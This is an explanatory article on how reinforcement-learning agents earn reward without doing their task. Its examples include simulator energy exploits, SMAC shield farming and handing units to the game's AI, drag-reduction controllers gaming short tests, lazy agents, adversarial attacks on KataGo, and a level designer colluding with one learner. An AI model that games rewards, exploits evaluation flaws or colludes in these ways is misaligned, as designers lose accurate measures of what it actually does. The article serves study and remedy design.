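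Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims's simulator at first calculated motion with a simple Euler method, which works well for slow movements but builds up errors in fast ones. Some swimming creatures evolved small body parts that twitched rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures exploited a bug in how the simulator handled collisions. They knocked the corners of two body parts together in a particular way, which threw them into the air.

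The simplest Euler method shows why twitching paid. It updates position with the old velocity instead of the new one. For a part that swings like a spring with angular frequency ω, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (hω)².

A physics engine that updates position with the old velocity adds energy to a swinging part at every step. With an assumed step of 10 milliseconds, a part that swings twice a second gains 1.6 percent per step, which a little drag can absorb, but one that swings ten times a second gains 39 percent. MuJoCo doesn't offer this method and instead updates position with the new velocity, which avoids the steady gain.

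Sims concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He added that this was an amusing but not always practical way to debug a simulator.

Other cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection support Sims. Some simulated soft-bodied robots sank into the floor between coarse time steps, and the force that pushed them back out gave them extra energy. In a program that Robert Feldt used to evolve brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier, some solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed. The simulator recorded the force as zero, so the landing counted as perfectly gentle.

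### A simulator that was itself learned

A physics engine's rules are written down, but a simulator can also learn its rules from examples. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated a video game based on Doom. Monsters in the game throw fireballs across a room, and the player earns reward for every step survived. The network learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict what would happen next. A small controller then practised on these predictions instead of the game.

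In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. This worked because the fireballs were only predictions, which depended partly on the agent's actions. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which gave it more information about the simulated monsters than a player would have.

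Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks less reliable by adding randomness to the predictions. With very little randomness, the predicted monsters failed to fire no matter what the agent did. Controllers trained under these conditions survived an average of 2,086 steps out of 2,100 in the learned simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. Controllers trained with the best amount of randomness averaged 918 steps in the learned simulator and 1,092 in the game. Too much randomness made the simulator so difficult that the controllers learned less.

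Flaws in a learned simulator are harder to repair than a bug in a contact solver, which an engineer can fix in the code. A learned simulator can be wrong about any situation that was rare in its training data, and an agent trained to maximize reward often seeks out unusual situations.

### Why training finds rare flaws

Training gives agents many chances to trigger a flaw. In hide-and-seek, agents played 380 million games, or about 91 billion steps, before box surfing appeared. An accident with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step would have happened roughly 90 times. A human tester taking ten actions a second would need more than three years of uninterrupted play to expect it once.

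Agents first trigger these flaws by accident because their policies choose actions partly at random during training, so they try pushes and angles that testers are unlikely to think of. An agent that always took the action it currently estimated to be best would rarely do anything unusual enough to trigger a flaw.

Reinforcement then makes a lucky accident more common. Suppose a seeker faces a closed fort with 100 steps left. The critic predicts a loss of 1 per step, or −100 in total. If an odd collision throws the seeker over the wall and it keeps the hiders in view, it receives +100 instead. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to this difference of 200 more likely, and it cannot distinguish a clever jump from an error in the engine.

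A single accident rarely turns a flaw into a strategy, because Baker and colleagues used a training method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The accident has to be repeatable, and it helps if the agents' existing behaviour brings them close to it. Once the hiders had learned ramp defence, they dragged ramps to the edge of the arena in game after game. If some of those ramps ended up pressed hard against a wall, the hiders met the conditions for ramp removal far more often than they would have in random play.

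The errors that Zhou and colleagues found mostly lowered the robot's score, so they are not learned exploits. But 19 episodes that contained an error still counted as successes, most of them in the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket. If a robot were still learning by reinforcement, training would reward whatever it had done just before a throw that landed there.

### Flaws in current robot training

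*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) describes how running a robot simulator's physics on a graphics processor, alongside the neural network, cuts training from days or weeks on thousands of ordinary processor cores to hours on a single graphics processor. This speed also lets a training run reach rare flaws in the physics engine sooner.

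Researchers still encounter such exploits. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), a simulated racing car learned to jerk its steering rapidly from side to side. The engine let the steering jump instantly between its limits without penalty, which a real steering motor cannot do. The researchers added a penalty for this oscillation instead of penalising all fast steering. The real car stopped slaloming and still cornered well, so the oscillation had apparently not been useful. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research. The first attempts to transfer policies from simulation to the robot also ran into simulator exploits, which training directly on the robot avoided.

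Contact errors are easy to overlook because many projects never measure them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reviews methods for training robot hands, often by having them imitate recorded human movements. Omnigrasp, one of these methods, has a reported grasp success rate of 94.6 percent, with no measure of how far the fingers sink into the object. Only one method in the review has such overlaps among its reported results, and they were measured in the reference movements, before the trained policy ran. A hand that had learned to grip by pushing its fingers into an object could therefore count as a success.

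## How do teams earn reward without doing their task?

Teams can earn reward for the wrong thing even when the physics engine works correctly. Two of the best-documented cases come from SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

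### Letting the enemy recover

The designers judged teams by how often they won, but trained them with a shaped reward that also counted damage, measured as the health and shield points that enemies lost. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that absorb damage before it reaches their health. If nobody hits a Protoss unit for a while, its shield regenerates.

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that teams that could have killed a Protoss unit instead waited for its shield to recover, shot the shield down again, and repeated the cycle. This is often called reward farming. Lone agents do it too. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of trying to finish the game.

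Dharna and colleagues write that SMAC's designers patched the exploit, but the patch can't have removed every form of it. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same behaviour on a SMAC map where three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. After brief training, the team won almost every battle. Later, its average reward rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers inferred from these curves that the team was keeping Zealots alive to keep earning reward from their shields.

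This map probably makes the exploit easy to find. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means staying out of reach of the chasing Zealots while killing them one by one. This takes at least 100 steps, which gives Zealots that aren't under fire time to recover their shields. A team that plays well therefore already earns some reward for damaging the same shield twice, and it can farm shields just by delaying the kills.

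### How many refills equal a win?

*SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the SMAC benchmark, reports that SMAC gives a team 1 point for each health or shield point it removes, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC then rescales the total so that a perfect battle should be worth 20, although regeneration can push it higher. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same values for kills and wins.

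A Zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Before rescaling, killing five Zealots without any regeneration is therefore worth

5 × (100 + 50) + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000.

Shooting down a refilled shield earns 50 points, so doing it four times earns as much as the bonus for winning. A Stalker's shot removes 13 points from a Zealot's full shield but only 12 from its health, so shooting the shield earns slightly more than bringing the Zealot closer to death.

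The time limit determines how many refills the team can collect. Suppose 150 steps remain, a refill takes 50 steps, and every surviving Zealot is one shot from death. For simplicity, this example leaves out the time spent shooting and the last few health points.

| Zealots left | Win at once | Farm three refills each, then run out of time | Farm three refills each, then win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 150 | 360 |
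| 5 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

With one Zealot left, the team would need five refills to make up for never winning, but with five left it would need only one refill from each. The team earns even more by farming refills and then winning just before the deadline, however many Zealots are left. A larger bonus for winning would not change this, because the team would still collect it at the end.

Good timing is difficult, though, because the observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list include no clock. A team that farms reward for as long as possible can easily run out of time and lose. This would explain why the win rate in the 2021 experiment became unstable instead of staying high.

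Discounting makes waiting less attractive. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used and one Zealot left, waiting n steps for a refill pays if

0.99ⁿ × (50 + 210) > 210,

which holds for waits of up to 21 steps. With five Zealots, the comparison is between 500 points later and 250 now, and the team can profitably wait up to 68 steps. If a refill takes 50 steps, discounting therefore protects the last Zealot from farming but not a group of five. With the hide-and-seek discount factor of 0.998, even a single Zealot would be worth a wait of up to 106 steps.

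Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding only events that agents can't repeat. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares three rewards in SMAX, a related benchmark: one for damage, a bonus given only when an enemy dies, and one given only when the battle ends. A team can't collect the kill bonus repeatedly for the same enemy, because enemies don't revive. However, agents receive less frequent guidance and learn nothing from the bonus until they kill an enemy.

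### Leaving the fight to the game's own AI

Removing the shaped reward doesn't prevent every exploit either. Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, recalled early experiments in which they trained teams without reward shaping. The reward went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

Researchers watching StarCraft II battles saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", which handed their units to the game's built-in AI. Foerster describes this AI as "pretty competent". It won battles, and the learning agents received the reward.

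The reward correctly recorded who had won. The designers wanted the learning agents to bring about the victories themselves, but the game did not require this. Running in one direction is also far easier to learn than coordinating several units under fire, so the agents were likely to discover it first.

Besides changing the boundary to stop this, the designers restricted the built-in AI in other ways in the published version of SMAC. In the ordinary game, idle units automatically fire back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the learning team so that the agents would have to find tactics themselves. They also let agents attack only enemies within shooting range, which limits their use of a built-in command that sends units to attack distant enemies. Without these restrictions, an agent could have earned reward for decisions the game's software made.

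### Less drag but more wasted energy

A team of agents has also earned reward for the wrong thing outside video games, in a simulation of flowing fluid. When a fluid moves quickly along a wall, turbulence near the wall increases friction, or drag. Engineers can reduce drag by blowing small amounts of fluid through the wall and sucking some back. In the simulations, researchers divide the wall into patches and let an agent control each one.

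*Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023) describes an early version in which every agent received the same reward, the percentage by which the team reduced friction across the whole wall. This reward did not include the energy spent on blowing and suction.

*Drag reduction or reward hacking?* (Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) examines a reward based on the pressure gradient, which measures how hard a pump must push to keep the fluid moving. Two faulty controllers achieved large drag reductions on this measure but increased the total dissipation, the rate at which the flow turns mechanical energy into heat. The agents had reduced the push needed from the pump by putting power into the flow through the wall.

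The researchers exposed this by counting all the energy entering the flow, which equals the dissipation when the flow is steady. Suppose a pump uses 100 watts without any control. If the agents cut the pump's power to 70 watts but add 40 watts through the wall, the reward shows a 30 percent improvement even though total power has risen 10 percent, to 110 watts.

Cavallazzi and colleagues also found a problem with credit assignment. The wall must not add or remove fluid overall, so the software adjusts the agents' outputs. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) describes the common method of subtracting the average output from each agent's output at every step. If three agents choose 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the average is 0.4, and the wall applies 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. If the first agent raises its output by 0.3, the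 value applied at its own patch rises by only 0.2, and the values at the other two patches each fall by 0.1. The training software therefore can't attribute what happens at a patch to that patch's agent alone.

Cavallazzi and colleagues included this adjustment in the calculation that training uses to improve the policy, so that the software could trace each agent's effect through it. They also gave the agents memory and a wider view of the flow, and they penalized the team for the true power used at the wall. The corrected controller achieved a 17 percent reduction, which they call conservative.

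Penalizing energy use did not completely solve the problem. In a follow-up, *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* (2026), the same researchers started with a trained controller, tested small random changes to it and adjusted it towards those that scored well. They ran this search twice, once scoring controllers on drag reduction minus penalties for jerky, uneven or excessive blowing, and once on net energy saving, which accounts for the power used at the wall. Each test lasted about 30 simulation time units, and the researchers then ran the selected controllers for 100.

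| Result | Search with penalties | Search for net saving only |
|---|---|---|
| Net saving in the short test | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Net saving in the longer test | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Drag reduction in the longer test | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Wall power as a share of pumping power | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The second search exploited the test's short duration. It seemed to find a much better controller, but the advantage vanished in the longer test. The controller's blowing had settled into a large travelling pattern and used three times as much wall power. That power was tiny compared with the pump's, so a short test of a turbulent flow could not measure it reliably. The damage was mild because both controllers saved about the same amount of energy.

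Reward can rise smoothly even when agents aren't doing their task as intended. *Toward fully stabilized flow control using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a single agent that learned to control jets. In one experiment, its reward settled at a stable value and drag fell considerably, but the agent did this by driving the jets to their limits, and the sideways force on the object rose to its maximum. The researchers redesigned the reward and gave the agent more information about the flow, which produced a controller that reduced both forces.

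### Free riding under a team reward

A single agent can also earn reward for work its teammates did. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. In a team of two with a shared reward, for example, one agent may do all the work while the other stays idle, and both receive the same reward.

In a hypothetical example, three robots search a building. The team's score is the number of rooms that at least one robot has searched. Robot A searches rooms 1, 2 and 3, robot B searches rooms 3 and 4, and robot C doesn't move. The score is 4, and under a team reward each robot receives 4.

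In the next episode, C tries searching room 5, but A happens to do badly and reaches only room 3. The score falls to 3, so C receives less reward for helping than it did for standing still, and it can't observe that A caused the drop. Sunehag and colleagues call such misleading signals spurious rewards, and they trace the lazy-agent problem to the fact that each agent sees only part of the environment.

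Teammates' good and bad runs average out over many episodes, but larger teams need more episodes. If teammates' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the number of episodes needed to detect one robot's effect on the team's reward grows in proportion to the number of teammates it has. A robot with 100 teammates would need about 50 times as many episodes as a robot with two.

An agent may also stop trying because its early attempts do harm. Once A has learned to search well, a clumsy C is more likely to block A's way than to find a new room. Training then makes C less active, so it gets less practice.

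A lazy agent is often the result of training that stopped short of the best policy, not an exploit. If C learned to search room 5 while the others did their usual work, the team would score 5 instead of 4. Idling becomes an exploit when each agent is penalized for its own effort. Suppose each robot receives a third of the team's score and loses 0.5 points for the battery power it uses to search a room. C would gain a third of a point and lose half a point by searching room 5, so it does better by staying put, even though the team as a whole would gain a net half a point from the search.

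Teams of language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding among their known failures, along with pseudo-parallelism, a form of reward farming. If training gives a coordinating model a bonus for dividing work among helpers, the model may start helpers that do nothing useful.

### Rewarding each agent's own contribution

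A difference reward pays an agent only for what the team would lose without it. If G is the team's score, z stands for what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ for the same situation without agent i, the difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

In the first episode with the three robots, this gives:

| Robot | Rooms searched | Team reward | Score without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
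| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | None | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The difference rewards add up to 3 instead of 4 because A and B both searched room 3, so the team would still have covered it if either one had been absent. In the second episode, C searches room 5 and the team scores 3. The team would have scored 2 without C, so C now receives 1 instead of 0 for its contribution, despite A's bad run.

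This reward also aligns each agent's interests with the team's. Agent i cannot change G(z₋ᵢ), because that term leaves it out, so any action by agent i that raises the team's score by 1 also raises its difference reward by exactly 1. In the earlier example, C would now gain 1 for searching room 5 and lose 0.5 for battery use, so the search would be worthwhile.

Suppose one hider in hide-and-seek builds the team's shelter, and without that hider the team would have been in full view. The builder's difference reward is 2 per step, because the team's reward would have been −1 instead of +1. A hider that stands idle inside the shelter has a difference reward of 0.

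The drawback is that researchers have to work out what would have happened without each agent. In a simulator this can mean an extra run for every agent, and they must decide whether the remaining agents would have behaved differently. An estimate is often the only practical option.

Value decomposition, the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, learns how to divide the credit instead. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states it as

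Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Q_tot is the team's expected future reward, and each agent's Q depends only on that agent's observations and actions. The software adjusts all the agents' Q values together until their sum matches the team's reward. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains that an agent then gets credit according to how well its own situation and action predict the team's result. Sunehag and colleagues report that this improved results on a range of tasks where agents could see only part of their surroundings.

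A simple sum can't always represent the team's reward exactly. If A and B can't see each other, for example, their separate terms can't fully capture that room 3 is worth one point whether one robot searches it or both do. Unnoticed help is another hard case. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents share a single key. Each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door, and the group earns a larger one if every door gets unlocked. An agent that leaves the key for the others makes the group reward possible, but the others may never see where the key came from.

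Better credit assignment also does not fix a faulty team score. If one Stalker shoots down a refilled shield, the team earns 50 points it would not have earned without that Stalker, so the difference reward is also 50. The Stalkers might just learn to farm shields more efficiently.

### Shaped rewards that agents can't farm

Shaped rewards cause farming when they pay for progress but take nothing back when the progress is undone. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999 called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s of the simulation a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in states that seem closer to the goal. When the simulation moves from state s to state s′, the agents receive the extra reward

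F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training.

In the battle against the Zealots, Φ could be the number of health and shield points that the enemies have lost and not recovered. With γ = 1, one round of shield farming then looks like this:

| Event | Reward for each point removed | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| The Stalkers shoot down a 50-point shield | +50 | +50 |
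| The shield regenerates | 0 | −50 |
| Total for the round | +50 | 0 |

The same cancellation works with discounting. Suppose a loop starts in state s and returns to it after n steps. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(s) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s).

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. The total depends on how long the loop takes but not on what the agents do in it. If the team could stay idle in state s for n steps, it would receive the same shaping reward. Repeatedly shooting down shields therefore earns no more shaping reward than waiting.

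When shaping rewards are summed over a whole episode, only the potentials of the first and last states remain. All policies start from the same conditions but may end in different states, so designers usually set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's total and can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues proved that this holds for any choice of potential. They also proved that any other shaping reward based on states and actions will change the best policy in some environments.

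If designers skip the final reset, a smaller loophole remains. A team could still prefer a defeat in which it damages many enemies to a safer attempt at winning, but it could not earn more by damaging the same shield repeatedly, because only the damage at the end would count.

The guarantee covers only the reward that shaping adds, so if the underlying reward is wrong, its best policy stays wrong. A shaped version of the pressure-gradient reward would still favour pumping power through the wall, and SMAC agents rewarded only for winning would still gain by handing their units to the built-in AI. A poor potential can also slow learning by leading agents in unhelpful directions, even though the best policy remains the same.

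In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents, showing that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged even if each agent has a different potential. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try during training.

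Shaping therefore can't rule out free riding. Suppose two robots earn a reward only if they lift a heavy crate together, and each attempt uses a little battery power. Neither robot can gain by trying alone, so both staying idle is an equilibrium with or without shaping. A potential that rises as the robots approach the crate may make both more likely to be there at the same time and discover that they can lift it.

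## How do agents exploit opponents and collude with partners?

Learned policies can have flaws, just as physics engines can, and an agent can earn reward by triggering an opponent's mistakes. Agents can also collude, which means raising their reward by cooperating in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

### Winning without standing up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) looked for such mistakes in games between two simulated robots in MuJoCo. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The players came from an earlier project that trained them by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

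Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long as the runner had trained. The blocker received reward only for the result of each game. Because the runner no longer changed, the blocker faced an ordinary single-agent learning problem, with the runner as part of the environment.

The new blocker won 86 percent of games against this runner, up from 47 percent for the original, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Researchers call this an adversarial policy, which wins by making a particular victim perform badly.

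To find out how the blocker did this, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent. They replaced its observations of the blocker's joint positions with fixed values from a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against the original blocker, but it then almost never lost to the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way.

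Blockers that moved at random or lay still on the ground won less than 1 percent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner. Training must have found especially disruptive postures.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a humanoid loses by falling over and so can't win from the ground. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly against four-legged robots, which Gleave and colleagues think is because these robots observe only 15 numbers for an opponent's joint positions, instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to tip over, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

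Further training protected the runner only against the blocker it had practised with. That blocker's win rate fell from 87 percent to around 10 percent, but the runner forgot how to play against the original blocker. It forgot less when the researchers trained it against both. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down in the runner's path and tripping it. The extra training may therefore have stopped attackers from winning by confusing the runner, so that they had to obstruct it physically.

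### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated runner was not especially skilled, so a stronger player might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them and win by controlling more of the board.

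KataGo learned by self-play. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy. Real training only approximates this ideal. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, with the amount of search measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

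Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could make only legal moves, but their search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the attacker passed too. Human players would normally agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The attacker was trained with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search.

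The researchers easily fixed this by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They next trained a second attacker against the repaired program, with about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

The second attacker found a much deeper weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

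With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacker beat it in 97 percent of games. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players. KataGo easily beats those amateurs but loses to the attacker, so no single ranking by strength can describe all three. Self-play against equally strong copies may never expose a weakness that only a strange and otherwise poor strategy can exploit.

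One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the computer attacker's games. Without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs. Without retraining, the computer attacker won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The human players presumably understood the general idea, while the computer attacker had learned to carry it out against KataGo in particular.

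### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2023.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the network type was to blame. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which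 can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
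| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | Retrained attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| New transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which does not use a ring, begins when KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves that the rule made illegal.

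Nearly all the other successful attacks still used rings. They differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A person who knows the trick can defend against all of them with little extra effort, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

The transformer failed too, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself. If no copy ever sets up a ring attack, the program doesn't learn to defend against one. Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo remained vulnerable after playing many games against ring attackers.

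The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defended program, but it almost never won once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways to find attacks might allow a much broader defence.

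Another option is to train against a varied pool of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing trained players and training an exploiter against each one. The exploiters succeeded 91 to 96 percent of the time against players trained with a simple method in which both sides learn independently. Training against a pool appeared to make players more robust, but no tested method reliably produced players that were hard to exploit.

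Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo shows the difference between beating it with good play and exploiting it. In July, Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes how he kept the position simple and protected his lead in the second game, which is sound conventional strategy.

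In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026), he described chaotic moves that lead the program on until it collapses, even when it starts with nine extra stones. This sounds like the ring attack and suggests that the weakness has survived, but a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a test against a known version of KataGo.

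### Crashing the opponent's program

An agent can also win by exploiting the software that runs its opponent. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a 1997 student tournament in a form of noughts and crosses, where programs tried to get five in a row on an unlimited board. One student entered a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away.

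The evolved program won many games by making such a move at the start. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. At one byte per square, for example, a board with a million squares on each side needs a terabyte of memory, vastly more than computers had in 1997.

The distant move had no value in the game itself and worked only because the opponents stored the board wastefully. A program that recorded only the occupied squares would have needed a few extra bytes and could have kept playing.

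### Exploiting an opponent that is still learning

KataGo and the simulated runner had stopped learning when the attackers trained against them, but an agent can also exploit the way an opponent learns. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a 2022 method that trains an agent to influence how its opponent's policy changes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents discovered extortion, a family of strategies that Press and Dyson had described mathematically in 2012.

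In a standard version of the game, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. An extortioner responds to each round with carefully chosen probabilities, so that the average scores satisfy, for example,

S₁ − 1 = 3 × (S₂ − 1),

where S₁ is the extortioner's score and S₂ is the opponent's. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner gains three times as much above the 1 point that both would earn by always defecting.

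The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more. It does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.9 points per round while the extortioner earns 3.7. An opponent that learns to maximise its own reward will therefore tend to cooperate. Extortion is a legitimate strategy in this game, but it would be an exploit if the designers had wanted the agents to learn fair cooperation.

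### A level designer that took sides

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED, a training method that led to an unusual case of collusion. In PAIRED, one agent designs levels for others, so that they can practise in more varied environments than people could build by hand.

A designer that earned reward whenever a learner failed could simply make every level impossible. PAIRED therefore trains two learners. The protagonist is the one the researchers want to improve, and the antagonist shows what is achievable. The designer and the antagonist both receive the gap between the learners' scores,

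G = U_A − U_P,

where U_A is the antagonist's score and U_P is the protagonist's. The protagonist learns to make this gap smaller. With some invented scores, the reward works like this:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The designer gets the most reward for levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist has not yet mastered. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to find harder levels. In experiments, Dennis and colleagues found that training on these levels prepared agents for unfamiliar environments better than training on random levels or on levels from a designer rewarded only for making the learner fail.

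The researchers also tried PAIRED on simulated robots learning to move. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designer could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. The designer applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, and the training failed.

Suppose two equally skilled robots each score 10 with normal joints, 6 with moderate resistance and 1 with strong resistance. The designer earns the gap between their scores, which is zero if it has to give both robots the same setting. If it can give the antagonist normal joints and the protagonist strong resistance, it earns 10 − 1 = 9.

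More generally, if f stands for the forces the designer chooses, then

max [U_A(f) − U_P(f)] ≤ max U_A(f) − min U_P(f).

The left side is the largest gap the designer can create when both robots face the same forces. The right side is the largest gap when the designer can choose different forces for each robot. Telling the robots apart therefore never reduces the designer's best possible reward and usually increases it.

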